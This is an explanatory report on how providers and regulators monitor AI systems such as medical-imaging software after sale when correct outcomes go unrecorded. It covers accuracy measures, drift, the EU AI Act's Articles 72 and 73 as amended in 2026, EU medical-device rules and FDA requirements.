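# Post-market monitoring of AI systems when outcomes are not labeled

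## What post-market monitoring is and why outcomes go unrecorded

Post-market monitoring means collecting and analyzing data on a product after it is sold, to find and correct problems. Regulators have long expected it from makers of drugs and medical devices. They now also expect it from companies that sell certain AI systems, such as software that reads medical scans or scores loan applicants.

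*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the system in its work. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, and the manufacturer is the firm accountable to it. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational page that sets no policy, similarly describes performance monitoring as regularly collecting and analysing data on a deployed system to see how well it does its task in practice and to detect degradation,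 misuse and safety problems.

Companies test these systems before selling them, typically by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of cases whose correct answers they already know. Hospitals then use the software for years on other patients and other scanners. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a discussion document, notes that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The factors it lists that can change performance include clinical practice, patient demographics, input data and how staff use the tool.

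Repeating the test in the field requires correct answers, and in ordinary use often nobody records them. The software also doesn't crash when its answers get worse. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory readings stay normal.

### Measures of accuracy, and a running example

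A label is the recorded correct answer or outcome for one case, used to score the system's output. The reference standard is the accepted procedure for getting that answer, such as having two specialists agree on a scan or checking two years of repayment records for a loan. The FDA's glossary calls it the best available method, but it can still give wrong answers.

The running example from here on is an invented product that reads CT scans of the head and flags those with signs of a brain haemorrhage, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Its customers put 10,000 scans a month through it. Four quantities describe how it does:

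- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the condition. Here it is 5%, or 500 scans a month.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags. At authorisation it was 90%, so the software flags 450 of the 500 and misses 50.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the software leaves alone. It too was 90%, so of the 9,500 scans without a haemorrhage the software flags 950.
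- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right.

| Scans per month | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The software flags 14% of all scans. Its positive predictive value is 450 / 1,400, or 32%: about two flags in three are false, although both headline figures are 90%. The reason is that scans without a haemorrhage outnumber the others 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields many false flags. In general,

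positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Prevalence can differ widely within one institution. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports a prevalence at Stanford of about 30% among emergency scans, 15% among inpatients and 5% among outpatients. With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90%, the formula gives positive predictive values of 79%, 61% and 32%.

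Most such software computes a score for each case and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* reports on a haemorrhage model tested on the same 491 scans at two thresholds. Its sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 71.0% at one threshold, and 82.0% and 89.5% at the other.

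If the score is meant as a probability, it should also be calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. In an example from the FDA's glossary, if a model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for example if every probability it gives is half what it should be.

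CINA v1.0, a haemorrhage detector made by Avicenna.ai, shows how far field results can differ from test results. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested it on 814 selected scans, 31% of which had a haemorrhage, using the consensus of two neuroradiologists as the reference standard. Sensitivity was 91.4% and specificity was 97.5%. Of the 247 scans the detector flagged, 233 had a haemorrhage, a positive predictive value of 94%.

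Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, then studied 61,704 consecutive scans from the US veterans' health service. Haemorrhage prevalence was 2.7%, and the software's sensitivity was 75.6% and its specificity 92.1%. It raised 1,192 correct flags and 4,464 false ones, a positive predictive value of 21%, and missed 384 haemorrhages. It returned an error on another 3,383 scans, according to the study's data record, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*.

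The lower prevalence explains much, but not all, of the fall in positive predictive value. With the validation study's sensitivity and specificity, a prevalence of 2.7% would have given a positive predictive value of about 50%. The rest of the fall, from 50% to 21%, comes mostly from the lower specificity and partly from the lower sensitivity. Some of that gap may be due to the veterans' study using the radiologist's routine report as its reference standard, whereas the validation study used a two-person consensus.

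### How performance changes after sale

The veterans' scans differed from the validation set from the first day. Differences can also build up over time. Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates three kinds of drift by what changes and what stays the same. Here, X is the input, such as a scan or a patient's test results, and Y is the correct answer.

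*Drift in inputs*, or covariate shift, is a change in the distribution P(X) while P(Y | X), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. For example, a clinic might start using a model built on elderly patients for younger ones, in whom the same findings still point to the same diagnoses. Accuracy may fall anyway, because software rarely handles all inputs equally well. In *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study of the product Viz.ai ICH, sensitivity was 94% for bleeding within the brain tissue and 44% for bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled cavities. If a hospital began to see more bleeding into the cavities, overall sensitivity would drop with no change to the software.

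*Drift in prevalence*, or label shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. Guan and colleagues give an outbreak as an example. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but positive predictive value and calibration change. A model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% have it.

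*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer being correct for a given input. For instance, new clinical guidelines may assign a different diagnosis to a patient with the same findings. This kind of shift is especially hard to detect without labels, because the inputs can look the same as before and the unchanged software keeps giving the old answers.

In practice, different kinds of drift can occur together. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened, partly because the rate of kidney injury changed and partly because its relationship to the predictors changed. The FDA also uses the terms for drift inconsistently. Its glossary reserves "data drift" for changes in the inputs, while its request for comment uses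 "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing.

### Four ways labels go missing

**Labels arrive late.** A prediction that a patient will die within 30 days of admission can't be scored until the 30 days are over. A bank that predicts whether a borrower will default within two years has to wait the full two years, and by then it may have replaced the model and economic conditions may have changed. Late labels are still useful, but they show how the system performed when it made the predictions, which may differ from how it performs now.

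**Nobody collects the outcomes.** In the running example, a radiologist reads each head scan and writes a prose report for the referring doctor. To turn that report into a label, someone has to decide whether it amounts to "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage" and match that to the software's output. Fang and colleagues describe this annotation as laborious and note that most retrospective evaluations therefore cover only small subsets of the data. Outside medicine, a school authority may use software to mark essays so that it doesn't have to pay a second examiner, which leaves no second mark to compare with the software's.

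**Labels exist only for some cases.** Between December 2019 and April 2020, a Swedish university hospital ran haemorrhage software on the scans of 2,306 patients. In *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024) compared 278 flagged scans with the specialists' final reports and found a haemorrhage in 229, a positive predictive value of 82%. They did not re-examine the 2,018 unflagged scans, which would include any haemorrhages the software missed, so the study gives no figure for sensitivity. Similarly, a bank that uses credit scoring learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Recording outcomes for some cases and not others, depending on the system's output, is called selective verification, and it can bias the figures that can still be computed.

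**The system's output changes the outcome.** Suppose hospital software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, the doctors treat the patient, and the patient does not deteriorate. The record can't show whether the warning was false or whether it was correct and the treatment worked. The same problem arises when software predicts that a railway bearing will fail and an engineer replaces it that night. Better record-keeping can't recover the label in either case, because nobody observed what would have happened without the treatment or the replacement.

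One product can have several of these problems at once. The bank's labels are both late and selective, and if the bank charges a higher interest rate because of a low score, the score may itself cause some of the defaults.

When an AI system writes text, there may also be no single correct answer to record. Two good doctors would summarise the same hospital stay in different words, and a draft that reads well may leave out a drug allergy. Before anyone can label such a draft, someone has to decide what counts as an error and how serious each kind is, and reviewers may still disagree when they apply the rules. Answers to fixed questions are easier to assess. Guan and colleagues cite a study that put radiology examination questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and repeated them some months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The researchers could check whether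 the new answers were better or worse because the examination had an answer key, which a discharge summary lacks.

### Who holds which data

Even when someone has recorded the outcome, it is often not the company with the duty to monitor. The provider of the haemorrhage software knows how the model works and keeps the test data from before the sale. After the sale, it sees at most the scans and the flags, and it may see neither if the software runs on the hospital's own computers. The hospital holds the patient record, which includes the radiologist's report, later scans, any surgery and what eventually happened to the patient.

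In the running example, a provider that can only count flags knows just the right-hand column of the table, 1,400 flagged and 8,600 not. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and false flags rise from 950 to 1,000, the software flags 400 true cases and 1,000 false ones. The total is still 1,400, so the provider sees no change, even though the number of missed haemorrhages has doubled from 50 to 100 a month.

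The EU AI Act does not fully close this gap. It requires providers to gather performance data throughout a system's life, but under *Article 72* these data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources.

Hospitals have the records but don't have access to the model. Fang and colleagues describe all FDA-cleared radiology AI in clinical use as a black box to its users, who see the output but not how it was produced. The American Hospital Association, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), wrote that this opacity makes flaws harder for hospitals to find, and that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may not have the staff for ongoing measurement. The association wants vendors to be responsible for the tools they sell.

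Manufacturers say they already monitor their devices. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, told the FDA that firms collect device logs and complaint information under existing rules, as RAPS reported in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Logs and complaints provide evidence, but not a set of labeled outcomes. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA received more than 100 comments on monitoring these devices, in which medical groups said manufacturers should do the work and device companies opposed new requirements.

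## What the EU AI Act requires after sale

The EU AI Act gives the provider the main duty to monitor a system after sale, even though the provider often can't see the outcomes. The duty covers only high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Most diagnostic software, including the haemorrhage detector in the running example, is high-risk for this reason.

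Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament had backed the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

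### The four paragraphs of Article 72

Paragraph 1 requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The paragraph does not specify a minimum number of cases or a frequency of checks.

The main duty, in paragraph 2, is for the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. Deployers "may" supply the data, but this wording doesn't require a deployer such as a hospital to provide any. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system continuously complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets the technical requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

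Paragraph 2 also requires the provider, where relevant, to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, such as a second program that also reorders the radiologist's reading list. The monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers. For a policing tool, the result of an investigation may be the only available label, and the police can withhold it from the provider.

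Paragraph 3 requires a written post-market monitoring plan in the technical documentation, the file that shows how the system meets the Act. Annex IV, which lists the file's contents, also requires a detailed description of how the provider will evaluate performance after sale. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The amended paragraph, as it appears in the Commission's online text, instead requires the Commission to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. According to Recital 41 in the amending regulation's explanatory preamble, the template is voluntary and the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. Duties for providers of Annex III systems will start three months after the guidance deadline.

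For medical devices, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) reviews the technical documentation before sale. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems. They must verify that their monitoring matches their documentation, but no outsider has to read the monitoring plan before sale.

Article 72(4) lets providers of medical devices and certain other EU-regulated products add the required monitoring elements to a surveillance system they already run, if this gives an equivalent level of protection. Financial institutions that provide credit-scoring or insurance systems can do the same.

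### Whether the Act requires outcome labels

Article 72 doesn't mention labels, a reference standard or an error rate. The argument that a provider needs labels anyway is based on Article 15, one of the Section 2 requirements. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

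Suppose the provider of the haemorrhage detector declares a sensitivity of 90%. It must collect data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Counts of flags aren't enough, since they can stay the same while missed haemorrhages double. Someone has to find out which scans actually showed a haemorrhage in at least part of the caseload.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns incident reports, supports this reading. Under the draft, a system malfunctions whenever it "fails to uphold the performance stated by the provider in the technical documentation". If the system is still judged against the declared figure after sale, the provider needs some way to check whether it meets that figure.

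A provider could point to the Act's wording in reply. Article 15 covers how companies design and develop systems, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy may be lower than the declared one. Article 3 defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose" (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The haemorrhage detector's purpose is to get urgent scans read sooner, so its provider might show performance with reading times alone. Article 72 requires only relevant data and a proportionate effort. A company with no access to patient records could track inputs, outputs and complaints and argue that this is proportionate.

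These are good arguments against a duty to label every case. They are much weaker as a defence of a plan with no labeled cases, because the provider then can't evaluate one of the requirements that Article 72 covers. The more convincing reading is that a provider needs some evidence about errors and may choose how to get it. How much it needs will depend on the system. Radiologists read every head scan anyway, so labeling a few hundred of them is a modest request. When acting on a prediction prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right, as when a machine is repaired before it fails, proportionality lets the provider collect less evidence. No court has ruled on this, because the duties don't yet bind anyone. The Commission's template may give a clearer answer.

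### Articles that supply or use the data

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help with post-market monitoring. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. A log from the haemorrhage detector might hold a scan number, a time, a score and whether the software raised a flag. This would let someone match the output to a radiologist's report later, though the log itself wouldn't contain the correct answer.

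That only works if the log still exists when the outcome is known. Article 26(6), as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, requires deployers to keep logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. A bank that predicts default within two years could delete its logs after six months, 18 months before the last labels come in. The bank arguably has to keep them longer to meet the "appropriate" standard, but six months is the only fixed minimum. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question.

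Article 26(5), in the copy published by INNOQ, also requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. Providers write these instructions, which gives them some leverage. The provider of the haemorrhage detector could instruct each hospital to compare 50 scans a month with the final radiology reports and send back the results. It is unclear whether a hospital that ignored this instruction would breach Article 26, because "where relevant" is vague and Article 72 only says that deployers may provide data, so a contract is a safer basis for obtaining the results. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

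Other articles determine what the provider must do with the data. Article 9 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks that post-market monitoring reveals. If hospitals report that the detector misses bleeding after surgery, for instance, the provider has to add this to its risk assessment and decide whether to retrain the software, warn users or narrow the intended use. Article 17 makes the monitoring system part of the provider's quality management system, its written policies and procedures for compliance. Article 20 requires the provider to take corrective action immediately, up to withdrawing or recalling the system, if it has reason to think the system no longer conforms to the Act.

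### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident, under Article 3, is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report such incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a reproduction of the legal text, gives the outer limits, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the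 incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests across several member states | 2 days |

The provider may first file an incomplete report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

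The Commission's draft guidance treats a link as causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the malfunction. This includes indirect causes, such as an incorrect image analysis that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The guidance also lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but a drop in accuracy is reportable only if it led to one of the listed harms. In the running example, 50 extra missed haemorrhages a month would not be reportable if radiologists found every one in time. If a patient died because an unflagged scan waited four hours in the queue, somebody would have to notice that the software had missed the haemorrhage and judge whether an earlier reading would have saved the patient.

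For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law. The draft guidance narrows this further, to infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. It leaves its example for medical devices blank, but a detector that missed haemorrhages far more often in one ethnic group might qualify. Deaths and injuries go through the reporting system for medical devices instead. A similar limit applies to Annex III providers who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

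The guidance is also late. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Companies could comment until 7 November, and the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025). There is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026, so providers have little official help with questions such as how serious a harm must be to require a report. The academic article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises that threshold as vague.

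### Sensitive data for bias checks

Checking whether the detector works worse for one ethnic group requires knowing the patients' ethnicity as well as the correct answers. EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of personal data and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The 2026 amendments replaced a narrower provision with Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

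The full text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets strict conditions. The provider must be unable to detect and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict and document access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

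Because of the deletion requirement, a provider that wants to compare this year's sensitivity by ethnic group with last year's would have to keep summary figures rather than patient records. The ban on sharing matters because hospitals hold the records that the provider would need to check its model. Article 4a(2) may help, since it extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. As a deployer, a hospital could compare the software's flags with its own patients' outcomes by ethnicity and send the provider only the totals.

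Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias. For providers of high-risk systems, it refers to Article 10, which deals with the data used to train, validate and test a system, so Article 4a may not cover routine field monitoring. It also does not permit the use of patient data to measure overall accuracy, so a provider that wants diagnoses for that purpose needs another legal basis under data protection law.

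### When the duties begin and which systems escape

The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also says the delay is limited to Chapter III. On a literal reading, providers should therefore already be monitoring.

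In practice, Article 72 does not yet require providers to monitor their AI systems after sale. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and hasn't started to apply. *Omnibus VII* (2025), a Commission presentation on its original proposal that the Council circulated, explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act that concern only high-risk systems therefore have no practical effect yet. The Commission's example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation, but the same reasoning covers Article 72, which also concerns only those systems.

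| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 formally apply, but no system is yet high-risk |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules that limit overlaps with product laws |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for products, including medical devices |
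| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The Act won't cover many systems even after these dates. Under the amended Article 111, it applies to a high-risk system that was on sale before the relevant start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, the date that counts is when the type and model was first sold. If the haemorrhage detector first goes on sale in 2027 and a hospital buys the same version in 2031, the Act won't apply to that purchase, and neither will the duties in Article 72. As an exception, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act doesn't define "public authorities", so it is unclear whether public hospitals count.

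This rule may discourage repairs, because retraining an old model whose accuracy has fallen may bring it under the Act, which would otherwise not apply. That would happen only if retraining counts as a significant change in design. The preamble to the original Act equates that phrase with "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An old system will never have had an initial assessment under the Act, so it's hard to say what its provider planned for.

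### Fines for a breach of Article 72

The breaches listed in Article 99(4) can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 72 isn't listed, but national authorities can still penalize a failure to monitor through the provider duties in Article 16, which are listed. Article 16, part of which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17. Article 17 requires that system to include post-market monitoring in accordance with Article 72, so a provider that doesn't monitor also breaches Article 16. Article 17 covers carrying out and maintaining the monitoring, so writing a plan without carrying it out isn't enough.

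National law may penalize breaches of Article 72 more directly, because the amended Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. They can choose warnings or other measures instead of fines. For small and mid-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts in Article 99(4).

The position is clearest for systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Office also supervises certain products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75c, it can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breaching any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) doesn't list. A recruitment tool whose provider also developed the underlying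 model would usually fall under this rule, and the provider would report serious incidents to the AI Office. The haemorrhage detector would not fall under it, because the AI Office doesn't supervise systems related to Annex I products.

### Parallel duties for medical devices

Makers of medical devices already monitor their products under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Its Article 83 is so similar to Article 72 of the AI Act that the drafters evidently used it as a model. It requires a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk class, which actively and systematically gathers, records and analyses data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime. The MDR then goes into more detail than the AI Act does:

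- *A surveillance plan* must contain suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing risks and benefits, and methods for investigating complaints.
- *A periodic safety update report* must summarise the findings and give sales volumes and an estimate of how many people use the device. Manufacturers update it at least yearly for the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa.
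- *Post-market clinical follow-up* is the continuing collection of clinical data from use of the device, for example through patient registries or new studies. A manufacturer that does none has to justify this.
- *Trend reporting* covers incidents that are not serious in themselves. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in their frequency or severity if it could significantly affect the balance of risk and benefit.

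Clinical follow-up is the duty most likely to produce labels. A manufacturer could have specialists re-read a sample of head scans every year, but the MDR doesn't prescribe that method, and the manufacturer may propose literature reviews and user feedback instead. Trend reporting depends on someone noticing and reporting failures. If hospitals usually complain of five missed haemorrhages a month and then complain of 20, the manufacturer has to investigate the rise. But the number of complaints won't rise if radiologists correct the additional misses without telling anyone.

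The related regulation on laboratory tests comes closer to requiring an error rate. Manufacturers must report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the performance they stated for the test. They need some form of confirmed result to detect that increase reliably.

Article 72(4) lets a manufacturer meet both sets of duties with one system and one plan. The provider of the haemorrhage detector could extend its MDR plan with a check of accuracy against the declared figures, a comparison between patient groups and a review of how users respond to flags. These additions would still have to meet the AI Act's standard of protection.

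### The dispute over double regulation

Device makers object to following two sets of rules for one product. They already face an outside assessment, a surveillance plan and incident reporting, and the AI Act adds requirements that the same notified body must check. The two laws also use different terms. According to the Commission's draft guidance, the MDR counts a malfunction as a kind of incident, while the AI Act names the two separately. One fault in the haemorrhage detector could lead to two reports, one under the MDR because a patient died and one under the AI Act because the fault mainly affected one ethnic group. Companies argue that following both laws costs money and delays useful products without making patients safer.

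Recital 37 of the amending regulation justifies keeping both sets of rules. It states that the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and lack of transparency. The MDR requires devices to perform as intended, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. Discrimination is also central to the AI Act but not to device law.

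The industry has a good case on post-market monitoring alone. Article 72 repeats much of the MDR in less detail, and a manufacturer that already labels a yearly sample would gain little from a second plan, though Article 72(4) already lets it avoid one. For devices, the AI Act mainly adds the Section 2 requirements, against which the manufacturer has to evaluate its data, so the case for keeping Article 72 depends on whether those requirements are worth keeping.

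The 2026 amendments partly met the industry's demands. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for products where another EU law gives equivalent or higher protection, if overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, binding rules that Parliament or the Council can block. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 72, though it could still narrow the monitoring duty indirectly. If the Commission limited Article 15 for radiology software, a provider would presumably no longer have to evaluate continuous compliance with the parts that no longer applied. A limit on Article 17 could likewise weaken the indirect route to a fine.

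A separate Commission proposal from December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would simplify the rules on medical devices, for example by requiring less frequent safety reports. It would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Only a few provisions of the amended Act apply to Section B products, and Articles 72 and 73 are not among them. The EU had not adopted this proposal when the July 2026 amendments took effect, and those amendments left medical devices in Section A.

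The amendments moved machinery to Section B and require the Commission to reflect Articles 72 and 73 in the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For aviation, by contrast, the amended law requires the Commission to take account only of the Section 2 requirements and does not mention post-market monitoring. If medical devices were moved to Section B on the same terms as aviation, manufacturers would keep their surveillance duties under the MDR but would no longer be expressly required to check in the field that their software still meets the AI Act's requirements.

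## What the FDA requires after a device is authorised

US law has no equivalent of the EU's Article 72. The FDA requires all device manufacturers to handle complaints and report serious harm, but only some to study how well their products work after sale.

A manufacturer's duties after authorisation depend partly on how the device reached the market. Most AI devices are in class II, the FDA's moderate-risk class, and go through a 510(k), an application showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (its predicate). The manufacturer of a new type of moderate-risk device files a De Novo request instead. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a regulation for that type of device with special controls, which are binding conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet. Class III devices carry the highest risk and usually need premarket approval, a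 more demanding review of the individual product.

### Duties of every manufacturer

Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR) covers adverse events. A manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. They don't have to report malfunctions that injure nobody.

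Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. An update that stops the haemorrhage detector missing bleeding after surgery would probably have to be reported.

Part 820 sets the rules for a manufacturer's quality management system. The amended version, in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The manufacturer must record and evaluate complaints, investigate them or justify not doing so, and correct the causes of problems. It must also gather feedback on products after sale, but has wide discretion over what to gather.

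None of these rules requires a manufacturer to find out how often its device is wrong. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and those specifications include every claim in the product's instructions and packaging. If the haemorrhage detector's instructions claim a sensitivity of 90%, a single missed haemorrhage is arguably not a malfunction, because a detector with that sensitivity is expected to miss one in ten, but a fall in sensitivity to 80% would be. However, the duty to report starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and nobody will notice such a fall without comparing the software's output with correct answers.

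US law imposes no general duty to measure a device's accuracy in the field. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) states that manufacturers "must monitor device performance" and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. However, that sentence rests on Parts 803 and 806, which deal with events and repairs, and guidance can't create binding duties of its own. The same draft says only that manufacturers "should" have a monitoring plan, and that the FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k).

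### Duties the FDA can impose on particular devices

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale. This applies to class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, as well as some implants, life-supporting devices and devices used in children. Under 21 CFR Part 822, the manufacturer must submit a surveillance plan within 30 days of the order and start the surveillance within 15 months. The FDA can usually require surveillance for up to three years.

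An order of this kind could require labels. For instance, the FDA could tell the maker of the haemorrhage detector to have specialists re-read a sample of scans from ten hospitals. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, wants the agency to examine how AI devices perform in the field when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output, and points to section 522 as an existing route. But the FDA needs some reason to single out a product, and if nobody measures accuracy, the evidence that would justify an order may never appear.

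The FDA can require continued evaluation and periodic reports as a condition of premarket approval, but few AI devices are authorised this way.

Special controls cover more products because they apply to a whole type of device. Most of those for AI software, including the ones in 21 CFR 892.2080 for software that prioritises urgent scans, concern testing before sale and the information given to users. That regulation would cover the haemorrhage detector, but its special controls would not require the manufacturer to test accuracy again after sale.

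### Skin-cancer devices that need labels after sale

In March 2026, the FDA imposed a much more specific duty on devices that help dermatologists judge suspicious skin lesions. The Federal Register order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved them from class III to class II. It was based on MelaFind, which images lesions at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, which measures their electrical properties. New devices of this type can now reach the market through a 510(k), so their makers avoid the annual reports and other requirements of premarket approval.

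The special controls set three main performance requirements:

- Physicians who use the device must classify lesions more accurately than physicians who don't.
- The software alone must have a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions that are likely to spread, unless the manufacturer gives a clinical reason for a lower figure.
- Testing must cover patients of different ages and skin types, and lesions on different parts of the body.

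Data collected after the device goes on sale must then show that it meets these requirements, unless the FDA decides that the evidence from before the sale is enough. The manufacturer must follow a protocol that the FDA has found appropriate, with rules on when the study starts, how it enrols patients and when the manufacturer reports progress.

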